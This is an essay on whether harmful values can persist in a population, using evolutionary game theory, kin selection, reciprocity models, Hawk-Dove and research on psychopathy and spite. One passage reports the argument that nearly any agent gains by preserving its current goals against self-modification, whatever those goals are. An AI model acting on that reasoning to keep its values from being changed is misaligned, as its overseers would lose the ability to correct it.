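# Can a harmful value system last? Selection, chance and self-modification in a population's values

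## What does it mean for a harmful value to be stable?

The survival argument is the claim that any population which lasts must value helping others, because a population that did not would die out. Versions of it appear in moral philosophy, in evolutionary biology and in speculation about life on other planets. A value, in this context, is a lasting disposition to treat some outcome as worth bringing about for its own sake, which is different from the behaviour that the disposition causes. In steps, the argument runs:

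1. A population survives only if its members help one another.
2. Members without a wish to help would not help enough, so a population without that wish dies out.
3. Therefore every population that lasts has the wish to help.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But they don't imply the stronger claim that people who like the argument often want, that no lasting population could have a harmful value system (a set of values whose holders regularly cause serious suffering or death to others). A population can look after its own members while tormenting outsiders.

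James Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, gives a careful version of this argument for human societies. Human infants are helpless for years. A group that did not care for them would not replace its older members and would die out, so any group that lasts must normally care for its young. Rachels reasons the same way about truth-telling and murder. Without truth-telling, nobody would have a reason to listen to anyone. If people could kill at will, everyone would avoid everyone else and large-scale society would collapse. He adds that people might then form smaller groups with others they trusted, but these would be societies with their own rule against murder. The rule he derives therefore protects a society's members, and his argument gives no reason to extend it to outsiders.

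In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin made a similar claim about animals. He wrote that the species with the most mutual aid are the most numerous and prosperous, and that the unsociable ones are "doomed to decay". This is too strong as a claim about all living things. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow points out in *Evolution Won't Go Away*, in the online magazine Cato Unbound, that sharks have been around for 450 million years, and they leave their young to fend for themselves. In *About this Issue*, in the same magazine, Barkow argues more narrowly that a species with high technology must be social and cooperative, because solitary animals, however clever, would be very unlikely to accumulate the knowledge. That is more plausible, and it is about the strongest version of premise 1 that can be defended.

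### The hopeful version

Some writers go further and expect goodness to grow with age. Charles Darwin thought in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that once people's sympathies had extended to a whole nation, only an artificial barrier kept them from extending to all nations and races (though he says in the same book that killing a brother would count as a duty among hive-bees). The futurist John Smart applies the idea to civilisations everywhere in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021). He believes that human and technological networks grow "increasingly good, the longer we survive", and that this depends in some way on their complexity. He cites Steven Pinker and others on the growth of restraint over human history, but concedes that there is little science to prove or disprove his belief.

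Smart describes a process of growth, in which each surviving network improves. The astronomer Carl Sagan described elimination instead. According to the science-fiction writer David Brin in Cato Unbound, Sagan supposed that species which fail to cure themselves of aggression wipe themselves out, so the old species that remain are peaceful. A reader of Smart's essay suspected him of mistaking elimination for growth. Smart had pointed out that organisms fail less often as adults than as embryos, and the reader replied that the defective embryos have died by then. Smart answered that mature bodies also regulate themselves better. That is true of bodies, but nobody has the data to separate the two processes in civilisations. The difference matters because elimination removes only those values that kill their holders.

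*Alien Axiology*, an essay on a discussion forum, also relies on elimination. It proposes a "universal value filter" that favors cooperation: a species that dominates weaker ones invites a stronger species to do the same to it, and a species too stupid to see this would not keep winning wars. This argument requires a stronger species to arrive and punish the conquest. A footnote sets aside the many extinctions humans have caused as mostly unintentional. Optimism about extraterrestrials persists. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) cites recent work on a moral duty to search for them, in the hope that they may help humanity progress. Barkow replies to all such views that species change through differential reproduction, not merely with time. He suggests that very old xenophobic species may simply have become efficient at extermination.

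### Harmful to whom?

A value can harm its victims, the people its holders act upon. It can harm its holders' reproduction by lowering their fitness, which is their expected number of surviving offspring. It can also harm the group by making the whole population more likely to die out. A value can do one of these harms without the others, and harm to victims affects whether the value lasts only if it leads to one of the other two.

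Imagine a village of 200 people who nurse one another's sick, share grain in bad winters and bring up one another's orphans. They also regard the suffering of the people in the next valley as good in itself, and every autumn some of them cross the pass and kill five. Suppose the raiders bring nothing home, lose nobody, and use only some idle weeks after the harvest. The raids then have no effect on births or deaths in the village. Now suppose the raiders bring back enough grain to keep ten more children alive each winter, and their own families eat first. The raiders leave more descendants and the village grows. The same five people die in both cases. The value would harm the village if the neighbours could strike back, so the raiders have reason to choose neighbours who can't.

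The economist Robin Hanson makes this last point in Cato Unbound, where he argues against the belief that aliens would be kind. He says violence has fallen over time partly because people have learned to fit their behaviour more closely to the context, so they pick fewer pointless fights and are quicker to exploit those who cannot fight back. His example is academics who are cordial among equals but write unfair reviews of rivals who cannot retaliate. Kropotkin also conceded that success in war depends on mutual aid within each warring side. In the invented village, the trust that gets people through the winter also makes the raiding party effective.

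The other two kinds of harm can also occur separately. *The Leaning Tower of Morality* (2017), a blog essay, predicts that a group of saints would beat a group of sociopaths, because the sociopaths would harm one another. Within a mixed group, though, a sociopath benefits by exploiting the saints, and the essay notes that selection among individuals usually works faster than selection among groups. Cheating then helps the cheat reproduce but harms the group. A population could also die out without any cruelty. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that advanced species die out because, without predators, they evolve to have too few offspring. The scenario is coherent, though the mechanism looks doubtful because family lines that had more offspring would ordinarily replace those that had fewer.

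### Stable against what?

A value can be stable against rare alternatives under selection, against chance, or against its holders' own choice to change it.

Selection is change in how common a trait is because its bearers leave more or fewer copies than others do. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy into wide use in 1973: roughly, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace by selection once nearly everyone follows it. Maynard Smith gave the credit to Price, who was, he wrote, better at having ideas than at publishing them, a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* preserve. For the exact definition, write π(σ, μ) for the payoff, in fitness, to an individual who follows strategy σ and meets one who follows μ. Then σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other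 strategy μ:

1. π(σ, σ) ≥ π(μ, σ); and
2. if π(σ, σ) = π(μ, σ), then π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ).

When newcomers playing μ are rare, almost everyone they meet plays σ. So the first condition is that μ does no better against σ than σ does against itself. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on the rare encounters with newcomers, and the second condition is then that σ does better against μ than μ does against itself.

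Suppose that a raid needs two willing people, and that the villagers pair up at random. The numbers below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), which doesn't name the strategies. Each entry is the payoff to the villager on the left.

| | Paired with a raider | Paired with a stay-at-home |
|---|---|---|
| Raider | 2 | 1 |
| Stay-at-home | 1 | 1 |

In a village of raiders, a lone stay-at-home gets 1 while the others get 2, so raiding meets the first condition and is evolutionarily stable. In a village of stay-at-homes, a lone raider gets 1, the same as everyone else, so the second condition applies. Staying at home fails it, because a stay-at-home paired with a raider gets 1, while two raiders together get 2 each. The peaceful village is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing alone, but raiders can still invade it. The people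 in the next valley are not players in this game, so their deaths would affect the calculation only by changing one of the four payoffs.

An equivalent definition makes "rare" precise. A strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when there is some threshold share of the population below which any alternative does worse than the established strategy. If a share ε of a raiding village stays at home, raiders average 2 − ε and those who stay at home get 1, so raiding does better for any ε below 1. If a share ε of a peaceful village raids, raiders average 1 + ε and those who stay at home still get 1. Raiding does better however small ε is, so staying at home has no such threshold.

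All of this assumes a large population, in which average payoffs are a good guide to what happens. In a village of 200, an avalanche on the pass could kill most of the raiders whatever their average payoff. In biology, genetic drift is change in how common a trait is due to chance in who reproduces, and fixation is the point at which every member carries the trait. Drift is strongest in small populations, and it can help one trait more than another. *How Altruism Might Have Evolved* (2016) reports work on cooperation by George Constable, who compares drift to a coin that wins £20 on heads and loses £10 on tails. In his model, random swings in the number of cheats help the cooperators more than they hurt them.

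Another kind of stability depends on the holders' own choice. A value is reflectively stable if its holders would keep it even if they could change it through self-modification, which means deliberately changing one's own values by acting on the brain, the genes or the program that produces them. Barkow doubts that an advanced species would do this to its core psychology, and asks why it would want descendants who were aliens to it. He allows that people might breed themselves to be less aggressive, but asks whether they would want children who could not defend themselves. Carl Shulman gives a more general reason in a forum comment: the resources an agent gathers will serve its current goals only if it keeps those goals, so preserving them is useful for nearly any agent. Neither reason depends on the goals being kind. A villager who thinks the raids are good has the same motive to keep that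 opinion as a nurse has to keep her compassion. Selection might also preserve a value that its holders would gladly lose. A man might hate his own temper, for example, even though it gets him fed.

### From values to behaviour

Evolutionary game theory studies strategies, which are ways of behaving. The survival argument is about a wish, so how well the theory applies to it depends largely on how wishes relate to behavior.

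People acquire values through genes and through learning. Genes pass from parent to child and influence dispositions such as attachment to infants. Learning can also spread values between unrelated people and within a single lifetime. The fitness of a learned value is the expected number of people who copy it, so a celibate preacher can have many cultural descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "evolution" in evolutionary models can mean change in beliefs and norms, and the same equations cover both genetic and cultural change. But the two happen at different speeds, and a learned value can spread while its holders have fewer children than their neighbours. The two kinds of inheritance can also merge. Barkow imagines a species that for ages lets only conformists breed. Its young would eventually learn the approved behaviour almost automatically, and acting otherwise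 would become unthinkable.

By either route, selection acts on people's values only through their behaviour. *Thou Art Godshatter*, a forum essay, describes an animal that has no appetite but values reproduction, and would eat because it knew it had to eat to reproduce. It would leave as many offspring as a hungry animal that ate the same meals, so selection would not favour either one. Values that produced the same behaviour in the past can later produce different behaviour. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, another forum essay, points out that parents would probably go on loving children who gave up their genomes altogether, so the love is distinct from the genetic success it used to promote.

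Behaviour depends on beliefs and circumstances as well as values. Rachels describes the infanticide that explorers reported among the Inuit, including one woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten at birth. He argues that Inuit parents valued their children much as other parents do. Food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and a travelling mother could carry only one baby. On his account, adoption came first and killing was a last resort.

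This leaves a gap in premise 2. A village needs people to nurse the sick and share grain, but they might do so out of pity, because they expect help in return, or because they fear how the others would treat them if they refused. As long as the behaviour is the same, the village survives equally well. To get from "the group needs help" to "its members must wish to help", a defender of the argument has to show that the other motives would fail in some situation where the wish to help would not. They might fail when nobody is watching and help in return is unlikely, for instance, but that needs separate evidence.

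### Essential, favoured, neutral, costly

A value is essential to survival if the population would die out without it. It is favoured if its holders leave more copies than non-holders, neutral if they leave the same number, and disfavoured if they leave fewer. The standard rule for selection makes the last three definitions exact. Under this rule, the share of holders in the next generation equals their present share, multiplied by their fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. For example, if 10 per cent of people hold a value and average 2.2 surviving children, while everyone else averages 2, the holders' share rises to about 10.9 per cent in one generation. If the holders average 2, their share stays at 10 per cent, apart from chance, and if they average 1.8, it falls to about 9.1 per cent.

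"Essential" is a claim about the whole population, while the other three compare people within it. The grain raids in the invented village are favoured but not essential, because the village survived before them. Helping may be both essential and costly, as it is for the saints in a mixed group. In that case nothing in the rule preserves it, so the share of helpers shrinks each year until too few are left and the group fails. A proof that helping is essential would therefore show only that populations which lose it will not survive, not that any particular population will keep it.

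### Arising and staying

A harmful value can be slow to take hold and still be hard to remove once it is common. In the payoff table, the first raider in the peaceful village gains nothing because he has no partner. His disposition might vanish with him, or last by luck until a second raider turns up. Once most villagers are raiders, though, a lone objector loses half his payoff. A species that came to treat eating its children as good, like the aliens in the science-fiction story *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, would be a more extreme candidate for the same pattern. An argument that such a species is unlikely to evolve would not explain what could dislodge the value if one did.

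Brin's account in Cato Unbound describes feudalism as a harmful order that is easy to start and hard to end. Nearly every society that acquired farming and metal, he writes, soon became a pyramid in which a few armed families lived off everyone else. Any gang with swords could take other men's wives and wheat, and so left more descendants, while the society as a whole stagnated and was badly governed. He thinks the more equal societies of the past two centuries have outperformed all the pyramids combined but are unstable, because new cheaters in every generation try to restore the old order. This is a novelist's sketch, not a measured result. If it is even roughly right, an arrangement that was bad for most of the people living under it lasted for thousands of years, and the better one has so far needed constant work to maintain.

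## Does an instinct to help others have to aid survival in order to last?

Many animal species survive without their members helping one another much. A sea turtle buries her eggs on a beach and leaves, so the hatchlings have to reach the water on their own. Barkow's sharks give their young no more care than that. Living in a group doesn't guarantee much help either. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, observe that many primates live in small groups whose members meet repeatedly, yet unrelated primates cooperate far less than people do. Helping is therefore not essential to survival in general, and where it does exist, it needs an explanation.

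By default, selection works against an instinct to help others. Suppose that an act of help reduces the helper's surviving offspring by c and increases the receiver's by b, where b is larger than c. If people meet at random and only once, helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount of help on average, but only helpers lose c. Non-helpers therefore leave more offspring, however large b is. Biologists call this the donation game, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives the general result that natural selection opposes cooperation without some further mechanism. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, go a little further and suggest that organisms probably save effort when effort gains nothing, unless selection specifically acts against this.

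The known mechanisms all make help more likely to reach other helpers, or their genes.

### Relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the case of helping relatives in 1964. Suppose a gene makes its carriers help a relative, and a share p of the population carries it. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that everyone has one copy of each gene, taken at random from the mother or the father. Relatedness, r, is the chance that two relatives inherited the same copy from a recent common ancestor.

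1. A carrier's relative is also a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p. Either they share the copy by descent or, failing that, the relative carries the gene at the population's ordinary rate.
2. A non-carrier's relative is a carrier with probability (1 − r)p.
3. Everyone whose relative is a carrier receives b, and every carrier pays c. Carriers therefore gain b[r + (1 − r)p] − c on average, and non-carriers gain b(1 − r)p.
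4. The difference between them is rb − c.

So the gene spreads if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. The share p cancels out, so in this simple model the rule is the same whether the gene is rare or common.

Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, because half the time they took their copy from the same parent. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, because each must have taken the copy from the parent who links the two families (1/2 × 1/2), and those two parents, who are siblings, must share it (1/2). Suppose helping brings a benefit of 3 to the recipient and a loss of 1 to the helper. Selection favours helping a sibling, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. It opposes helping a cousin, because 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1. The benefit would have to exceed 8 for selection to favour helping a cousin.

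People can tell strangers from family, so mistaking one for the other doesn't explain how the rule could cover kindness to strangers. Fehr and Henrich point out that parents have no trouble favouring their own children over other people's, even when all the children live in one household.

### Partners and reputations

Helping can also benefit the helper directly, when the recipient later returns the help. Robert Trivers described this in 1971, and *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* lists the conditions he gave: help must take little from the giver and be valuable to the recipient, the two individuals must be likely to meet again, and they must trust each other, since either could take the help and give nothing back. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later invited experts to submit strategies for a computer tournament of repeated games. The winner was tit-for-tat,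 which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod and Hamilton published an evolutionary analysis of it in 1981.

Suppose that after each round, the same two people play another with probability w. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) on average over the whole relationship. Someone who always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, w must exceed 1/3, so pairs need to play only slightly more than 1.5 rounds on average.

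This shows that reciprocity can last once it is common. It doesn't explain how reciprocity starts, because a lone reciprocator among people who always defect loses c at every first meeting and gets nothing back. His position is like that of the lone raider in the peaceful village, but slightly worse.

Indirect reciprocity, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled in the late 1990s, works through reputation. A villager who helps a neighbour later gets help from a third person who has heard about it. In a simple version, helpers refuse only people they know to be defectors, and q is the chance that they know a defector is one. A helper gains b − c for each favour received and given, while a defector gains (1 − q)b, because people who haven't heard the news still help him. The helper does better if qb > c. With the same numbers, news of a defector has to reach more than a third of the people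 he asks for help. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, add that people have to observe and judge one another. If their information is incomplete, they can disagree about who deserves help even when they share the same norm, and cooperation can break down.

Generosity may also benefit givers by displaying qualities that attract rewards larger than what they gave away. Qirko, in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, lists this mechanism, called costly signalling, alongside kinship and reciprocity.

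In each case, helping passes on at least as many copies of the helper's genes as not helping would, and this can be true whether or not the population needs the help to survive. None of these mechanisms obviously explains a gift that nobody else will hear about, made to a stranger the giver will never meet again.

### Kindness that does not pay

People do make such gifts. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she doesn't plan to visit again. Laboratory games show the same behaviour under more controlled conditions. In one that Fehr and Henrich describe, two anonymous players move in turn and play only once. If both cooperate they get 5 each, and if both defect they get 2 each. If the first player cooperates, the second can take 7 by defecting and leave the first with nothing. In versions where players can choose how much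 to give, 40 to 60 per cent of second players typically return more when they are given more, although they gain nothing by it. In several similar experiments, even the experimenters could not see what any individual had done.

Selection may never have favoured kindness itself. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that kindness came from the way our ancestors predicted one another, which they needed to do partly to find out who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain similar to the other person's, so he could pretend to be that person and see what he would think. Pretending also produces real feeling, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess and say the real story is probably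 more complicated.

If this theory is right, sympathy could persist without ever having helped anyone survive, as long as prediction remained useful and it was hard to stop prediction from leaking into feeling. But sympathy that leads people to give away food makes them less likely to survive, so a mutation that blocked the feeling and kept the prediction would spread if it arose. Prediction without sympathy seems possible, since a torturer needs to know what hurts, and the supplement acknowledges that people sometimes switch their sympathy off. The theory therefore explains how sympathy might have arisen better than it explains why sympathy would last when it makes survival less likely.

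Other minds might do without an instinct to help others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups, and whose instincts came to distinguish relatives by the relatedness used in Hamilton's rule, such as 50 per cent for a sibling and 12.5 per cent for a cousin. These aliens might form alliances by explicit agreement and never develop a kindness that could extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of the alien species people met cared about outsiders. They expect such care even less from an AI, which doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that it could use as a template for modelling people.

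Kindness might also be a rule of thumb that people now apply too widely. In a small band, you will meet nearly everyone again, so it seldom goes wrong to be decent to whoever is in front of you. People who kept following that rule in cities would tip waiters they will never see again. Researchers call this the mismatch hypothesis. As Fehr and Henrich describe it, the generosity is out of equilibrium: once one-off encounters are common, selection should gradually reduce it, although a trait can linger for a long time after selection stops maintaining it. In another version, the rule comes from habit rather than genes, and people who benefit from cooperating in daily life come to cooperate without thinking. The evidence for that is mixed at best. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* reports that people's first impulses are selfish and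 that the habits have little effect.

### Betting on a second meeting

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that generosity to strangers would have evolved even if one-off encounters had always been common. Nobody can be certain that they won't meet a stranger again. Snubbing a future partner may mean losing years of favours, which is much worse than wasting one favour on someone you never see again. Selection should therefore produce people who risk wasting the favour.

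They tested this with simulations. In each generation the program sorted 500 agents into pairs, and each pair played either a single round of the donation game or a repeated game. Between runs the researchers varied three things:

- the share of one-off pairs, from 10 to 90 per cent;
- the average length of a repeated game, from 2 to 100 rounds;
- the benefit of helping, from 1.5 to 10 times its cost.

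The agents were not told which game they were in. They saw only a number, which tended to be higher in repeated games and stood for cues such as an accent or the distance from home. The gap between the numbers for the two kinds of game also varied between runs. Agents who chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and agents who chose to defect kept defecting. The agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with small mutations, for 10,000 generations.

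In half of the simulations, the agents judged the odds as accurately as the cues allowed. Their rate of cooperation in games they believed were one-off started close to zero and could evolve. In a typical case, half the pairs were one-off and help was worth three times what the helper gave up. An agent who believed a game was one-off was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Even so, agents evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the games they believed were one-off if repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and in 96 per cent if they averaged 10. When clearer cues cut the error rate to 7 per cent, agents in the ten-round case still cooperated in 47 per cent of the games they believed were one-off.

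A rough calculation shows why. In the case with a 16 per cent chance of a ten-round game, suppose that the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the game is one-off, cooperating yields 1 less than defecting. If it is repeated, cooperating for ten rounds yields 20 and defecting yields 3, so cooperating gains 17. The average gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9.

In the other simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to conclude that a game was one-off evolved. They became very reluctant to draw that conclusion. With similar settings, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of the games that really were one-off and defected in only 1 per cent of the repeated ones. The effect was smaller but persisted when agents sometimes defected by accident and their partners never forgave them.

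In this model, agents who help even when they expect nothing back leave more offspring than careful ones, even though some of their gifts are wasted. This gives some support to the survival argument's second premise.

### Does repetition explain enough?

Several researchers doubt that repeated meetings can explain so much generosity, and most of them think that competition between groups must have played a part. Fehr and Henrich had raised two difficulties for the mismatch hypothesis in general. The first is that people can tell repeated meetings from single ones. In experiments by Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could pay into a common pot and punish one another, they contributed 95 per cent of their money when the group stayed together and 60 to 70 per cent when they met only once. This does little to weaken Delton and colleagues' argument, because their agents could also tell the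 difference and were generous anyway. The second, more serious difficulty is that other primates also meet repeatedly, yet nothing like human generosity has appeared among them, even in zoos where they live in unusually large groups. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection for generosity was especially strong in humans because human exchanges are so valuable and so often repeated. That is plausible, but a simulation can't establish it.

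Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the model with its original strategies and got similar results. In the original, an agent who defected in the first round had to defect in every later round. Zefferman then added repentant defectors, who defect against a stranger but begin to cooperate if they meet again, so they lose much less by mistaking a repeat partner for a one-off. He also calculated what happens when agents have no cues about whether they will meet again, 70 per cent of encounters are one-off and the rest average ten rounds. Cooperating in the first round is then stable against permanent defectors if the help is worth at least about 1.4 times what the helper gives up, but against repentant defectors it must be worth 3.7 times as much as the helper gives up.

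Generosity to strangers almost disappeared when he added a few partners who overlook a single defection and repentant defectors who exploit them. Without cues, generosity was stable in 160 of 250 combinations of settings when the defectors simply repented, but in none when both the forgiving partners and the exploitative defectors were present.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied to Zefferman in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*. They claimed his work as support, and his first set of runs does reproduce theirs. They give the example of a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a man at the airport, then meets him the next day at a job interview and learns that he is the head of the department. The snub could do her a lot of harm, but only if the man holds it against her. Zefferman argues that people apologise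 and forgive, so a model without apologies overstates the harm done by a bad first impression.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found a weakness in repeated cooperation of any kind. In their models, a player could give a partner any part of an endowment, the gift doubled in value, and the partner could give something back. Cooperation evolved and lasted only when the researchers restricted how players could respond. It collapsed once they allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving a little more than one received from a stingy partner and a little less than one received from a generous one. When everyone opens with a large gift, small differences in how players respond hardly affect their payoffs, so those responses drift by chance. Eventually this drift allows ambiguous players to spread, and players who give less at every turn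 then replace the ambiguous players. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

Repeated meetings and competition between groups each rarely sustained cooperation alone, but together they often did. Players that evolved under both were generous within their own group and grudging outside it. The researchers found the same pattern among Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea, who made much larger opening gifts to partners from their own group. The match is impressive, though learned custom could produce this pattern as well as evolved instinct. Krasnow and colleagues still hold that selection among individuals is enough for cooperation in groups, provided that people can punish those who don't contribute. In the models so far, whether repeated meetings produce kindness to strangers depends heavily on which strategies the modeller allows, so the models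 are a poor basis for saying that any lasting species must be kind to strangers.

### A weaker first premise

The turtles and sharks show that the survival argument's first premise is false as stated. A weaker premise might be true, that a large society whose members depend on one another's work lasts only if enough of them help. Krasnow and colleagues write that people in every known society, past and present, have made sacrifices for shared benefits. That fits the weaker premise but doesn't prove it, because all those societies are human and share one evolutionary history.

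Even the modest premise covers only help for fellow members, such as the villagers give one another between raids, and it doesn't establish what must motivate the helpers. The simulations by Delton and colleagues give good reason to think that a wish to help can work better than calculation, but they are based on the assumption that a bad start with someone is hard to repair. In a village where people forgive a bad start, a man who waits to see whether a newcomer is staying before sharing his bread may do better than one who shares it at once.

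## When does natural selection favour harming over helping?

Suppose the newcomer will leave the village in the morning, and nobody will ever hear how the villagers treated him. Then none of the mechanisms that reward kindness can work. Game theorists call this a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each of two people can help or refuse. As before, help is worth 3 to the receiver and takes 1 from the giver, so two helpers end up with 2 each and two refusers with 0. If only one of them helps, he loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each person ends up 1 point better off by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both help than if they both refuse.

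To follow this over generations, suppose everyone also gets 10 points from other sources, meets one random partner, and leaves offspring in proportion to their total points.

1. If a share p of the population helps, a helper averages 10 + 3p − 1 and a refuser averages 10 + 3p.
2. When 90 per cent help, helpers average 11.7, refusers 12.7 and the whole population 11.8.
3. The helpers' share in the next generation is therefore 0.9 × 11.7 / 11.8, or about 89.2 per cent.
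4. The gap of 1 point never closes, so the share falls every generation. After about 50 generations fewer than 10 per cent help, and the population's average has dropped to about 10.2.

Refusing to help is evolutionarily stable because a lone helper among refusers loses 1 point while the refusers lose nothing. Nearly everyone ends up worse off than the first helpers were, but selection depends only on who does better than their contemporaries.

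The biologist George Williams uses alarm calls as an example in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988). A flock or herd might lose fewer members if each animal called out on seeing a predator. But a call can draw the predator to the caller, so an animal that silently saves itself survives better. Calling can still evolve if it protects relatives. In ground squirrels and similar rodents, the alarms come mainly from animals of the age and sex most likely to have close kin nearby.

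Doing harm is different from refusing to help, though. Selection favours harm only if hurting others brings some advantage, such as food, mates or fewer competitors.

### Fighting for a prize

Biologists study fights over food or territory with a game called Hawk-Dove, which grew out of Maynard Smith and Price's work in 1973. Two animals want a prize worth 2. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4. Doves threaten but retreat if attacked, and two doves each have an even chance of the prize. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each averages −1. The entries give the average payoff to the animal on the left.

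| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 3h, and a dove's is 1 − h. These are equal when h is one half. Hawks do better than doves below that share and become more common, but do worse above it and become rarer, so the population settles at half hawks.

Animals in a population of doves average 1 point per meeting, but at the stable mix hawks and doves both average 0.5. A quarter of all meetings are between two hawks, and each of those fights destroys 4 points, which accounts for the whole loss. No animal can do better by changing its own behaviour, so the population stays at this mix.

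This outcome depends on injuries being severe relative to the prize. Violence can spread further when injuries are milder. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury takes away only 2, two hawks average 1 each, which is better than the 0 a dove gets against a hawk. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and selection produces a population of only hawks, who get 1 each where doves would have had 2.

The same stable mix can arise in two ways. Half the animals might always fight, or every animal might fight half the time. Both give the same payoffs, so we can't tell from the game whether a population contains a separate violent type.

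### A minority of exploiters

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey argued that such a type exists among humans. Psychopathy, which she called by the older name sociopathy, is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, deceit, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Mealey thought that selection maintains a small, fixed percentage of sociopaths through frequency dependence, meaning that a trait's success depends on how common it is. A few exploiters prosper because most people they meet are trusting. If exploiters became common, people would be more wary, and exploiters would meet one another more often.

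Some animals have strategies of this kind. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, mention the bluegill sunfish, in which large males invest in growth and parental care while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. In their review of the evidence on people, they put psychopathy at around 1 to 3 per cent of the population and cite estimates that 40 to 60 per cent of the variation is genetic. People with psychopathic traits also cooperate less in laboratory games. These findings fit Mealey's account, but she predicted only that the share would be low, so many other figures would have fitted too.

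Psychopathic traits, however, vary by degree, so the line between a psychopath and everyone else is partly a clinical convention. People also adapt their behaviour to circumstances more than sunfish do, and Ene and colleagues doubt that a fixed exploitative type exists.

The main rival explanation is harmful mutation. In a 2006 article on common, heritable mental disorders such as schizophrenia, Keller and Miller considered whether these disorders persist because thousands of genes affect the brain and new mutations keep damaging them. Suppose that a mutation damages a particular gene in 1 of every 100,000 births, and that carriers leave 1 per cent fewer offspring. Selection then removes damaged copies as fast as mutation adds them when 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene is damaged (0.00001 / 0.01). If there were 1,000 such genes and everyone had a single copy of each, the average person would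 carry about one damaged copy, and some people would carry several. If psychopathy arises this way, it could persist indefinitely even though selection acts against it in every generation.

The frequency-dependence explanation predicts that psychopaths have about as many descendants as other people once their share of the population is stable, while the mutation explanation predicts that they have fewer. The studies that Ene and colleagues collected gave conflicting results. In one community sample, men and women with higher psychopathy scores had fewer children. In another sample, of people past childbearing age, those who scored high on traits such as charm and manipulation had more children but fewer grandchildren. Most other studies counted sexual partners or measured attitudes to parenting, which are poor substitutes for counting descendants.

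Researchers have also looked for indirect evidence that psychopathy is an adaptation. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, pooled 16 studies of handedness. Disturbed brain development makes people less likely to be right-handed, so if psychopathy were a disorder, psychopaths should be right-handed less often than other people. The results were inconclusive, according to Big Think's *How psychopathy might be an evolutionary adaptation*. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend their earlier finding that more psychopathic offenders were less likely to attack genetic relatives, which they take as a sign of an evolved strategy. Critics dispute that reading. The biologist Wim Crusio called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning flawed in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), and argued in *The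 sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004) that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well. That still seems right. Even if Mealey was correct, her mechanism keeps exploiters rare, because they need other people to be trusting.

### Harm at a loss

A psychopath who steals gains from the theft, but harming another can also reduce one's own reproduction. Biologists call this spite, and in 1970 Hamilton asked whether selection could favour it. Suppose that N individuals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, and one of them gives up c offspring to destroy d of another's.

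1. The population as a whole loses c + d, so the average loss per individual is (c + d)/N.
2. The attacker gains on the others only if his own loss is smaller than the average, so c < (c + d)/N.
3. This simplifies to d > (N − 1)c.

In a village of 200, selection favours harming only if the victim loses more than 199 times as much as the attacker. Among five castaways, the threshold is four times as much. Hamilton's rule gives the same thresholds if relatedness can be negative. Relatedness is negative when the victim is less likely than the average competitor to carry the attacker's gene.

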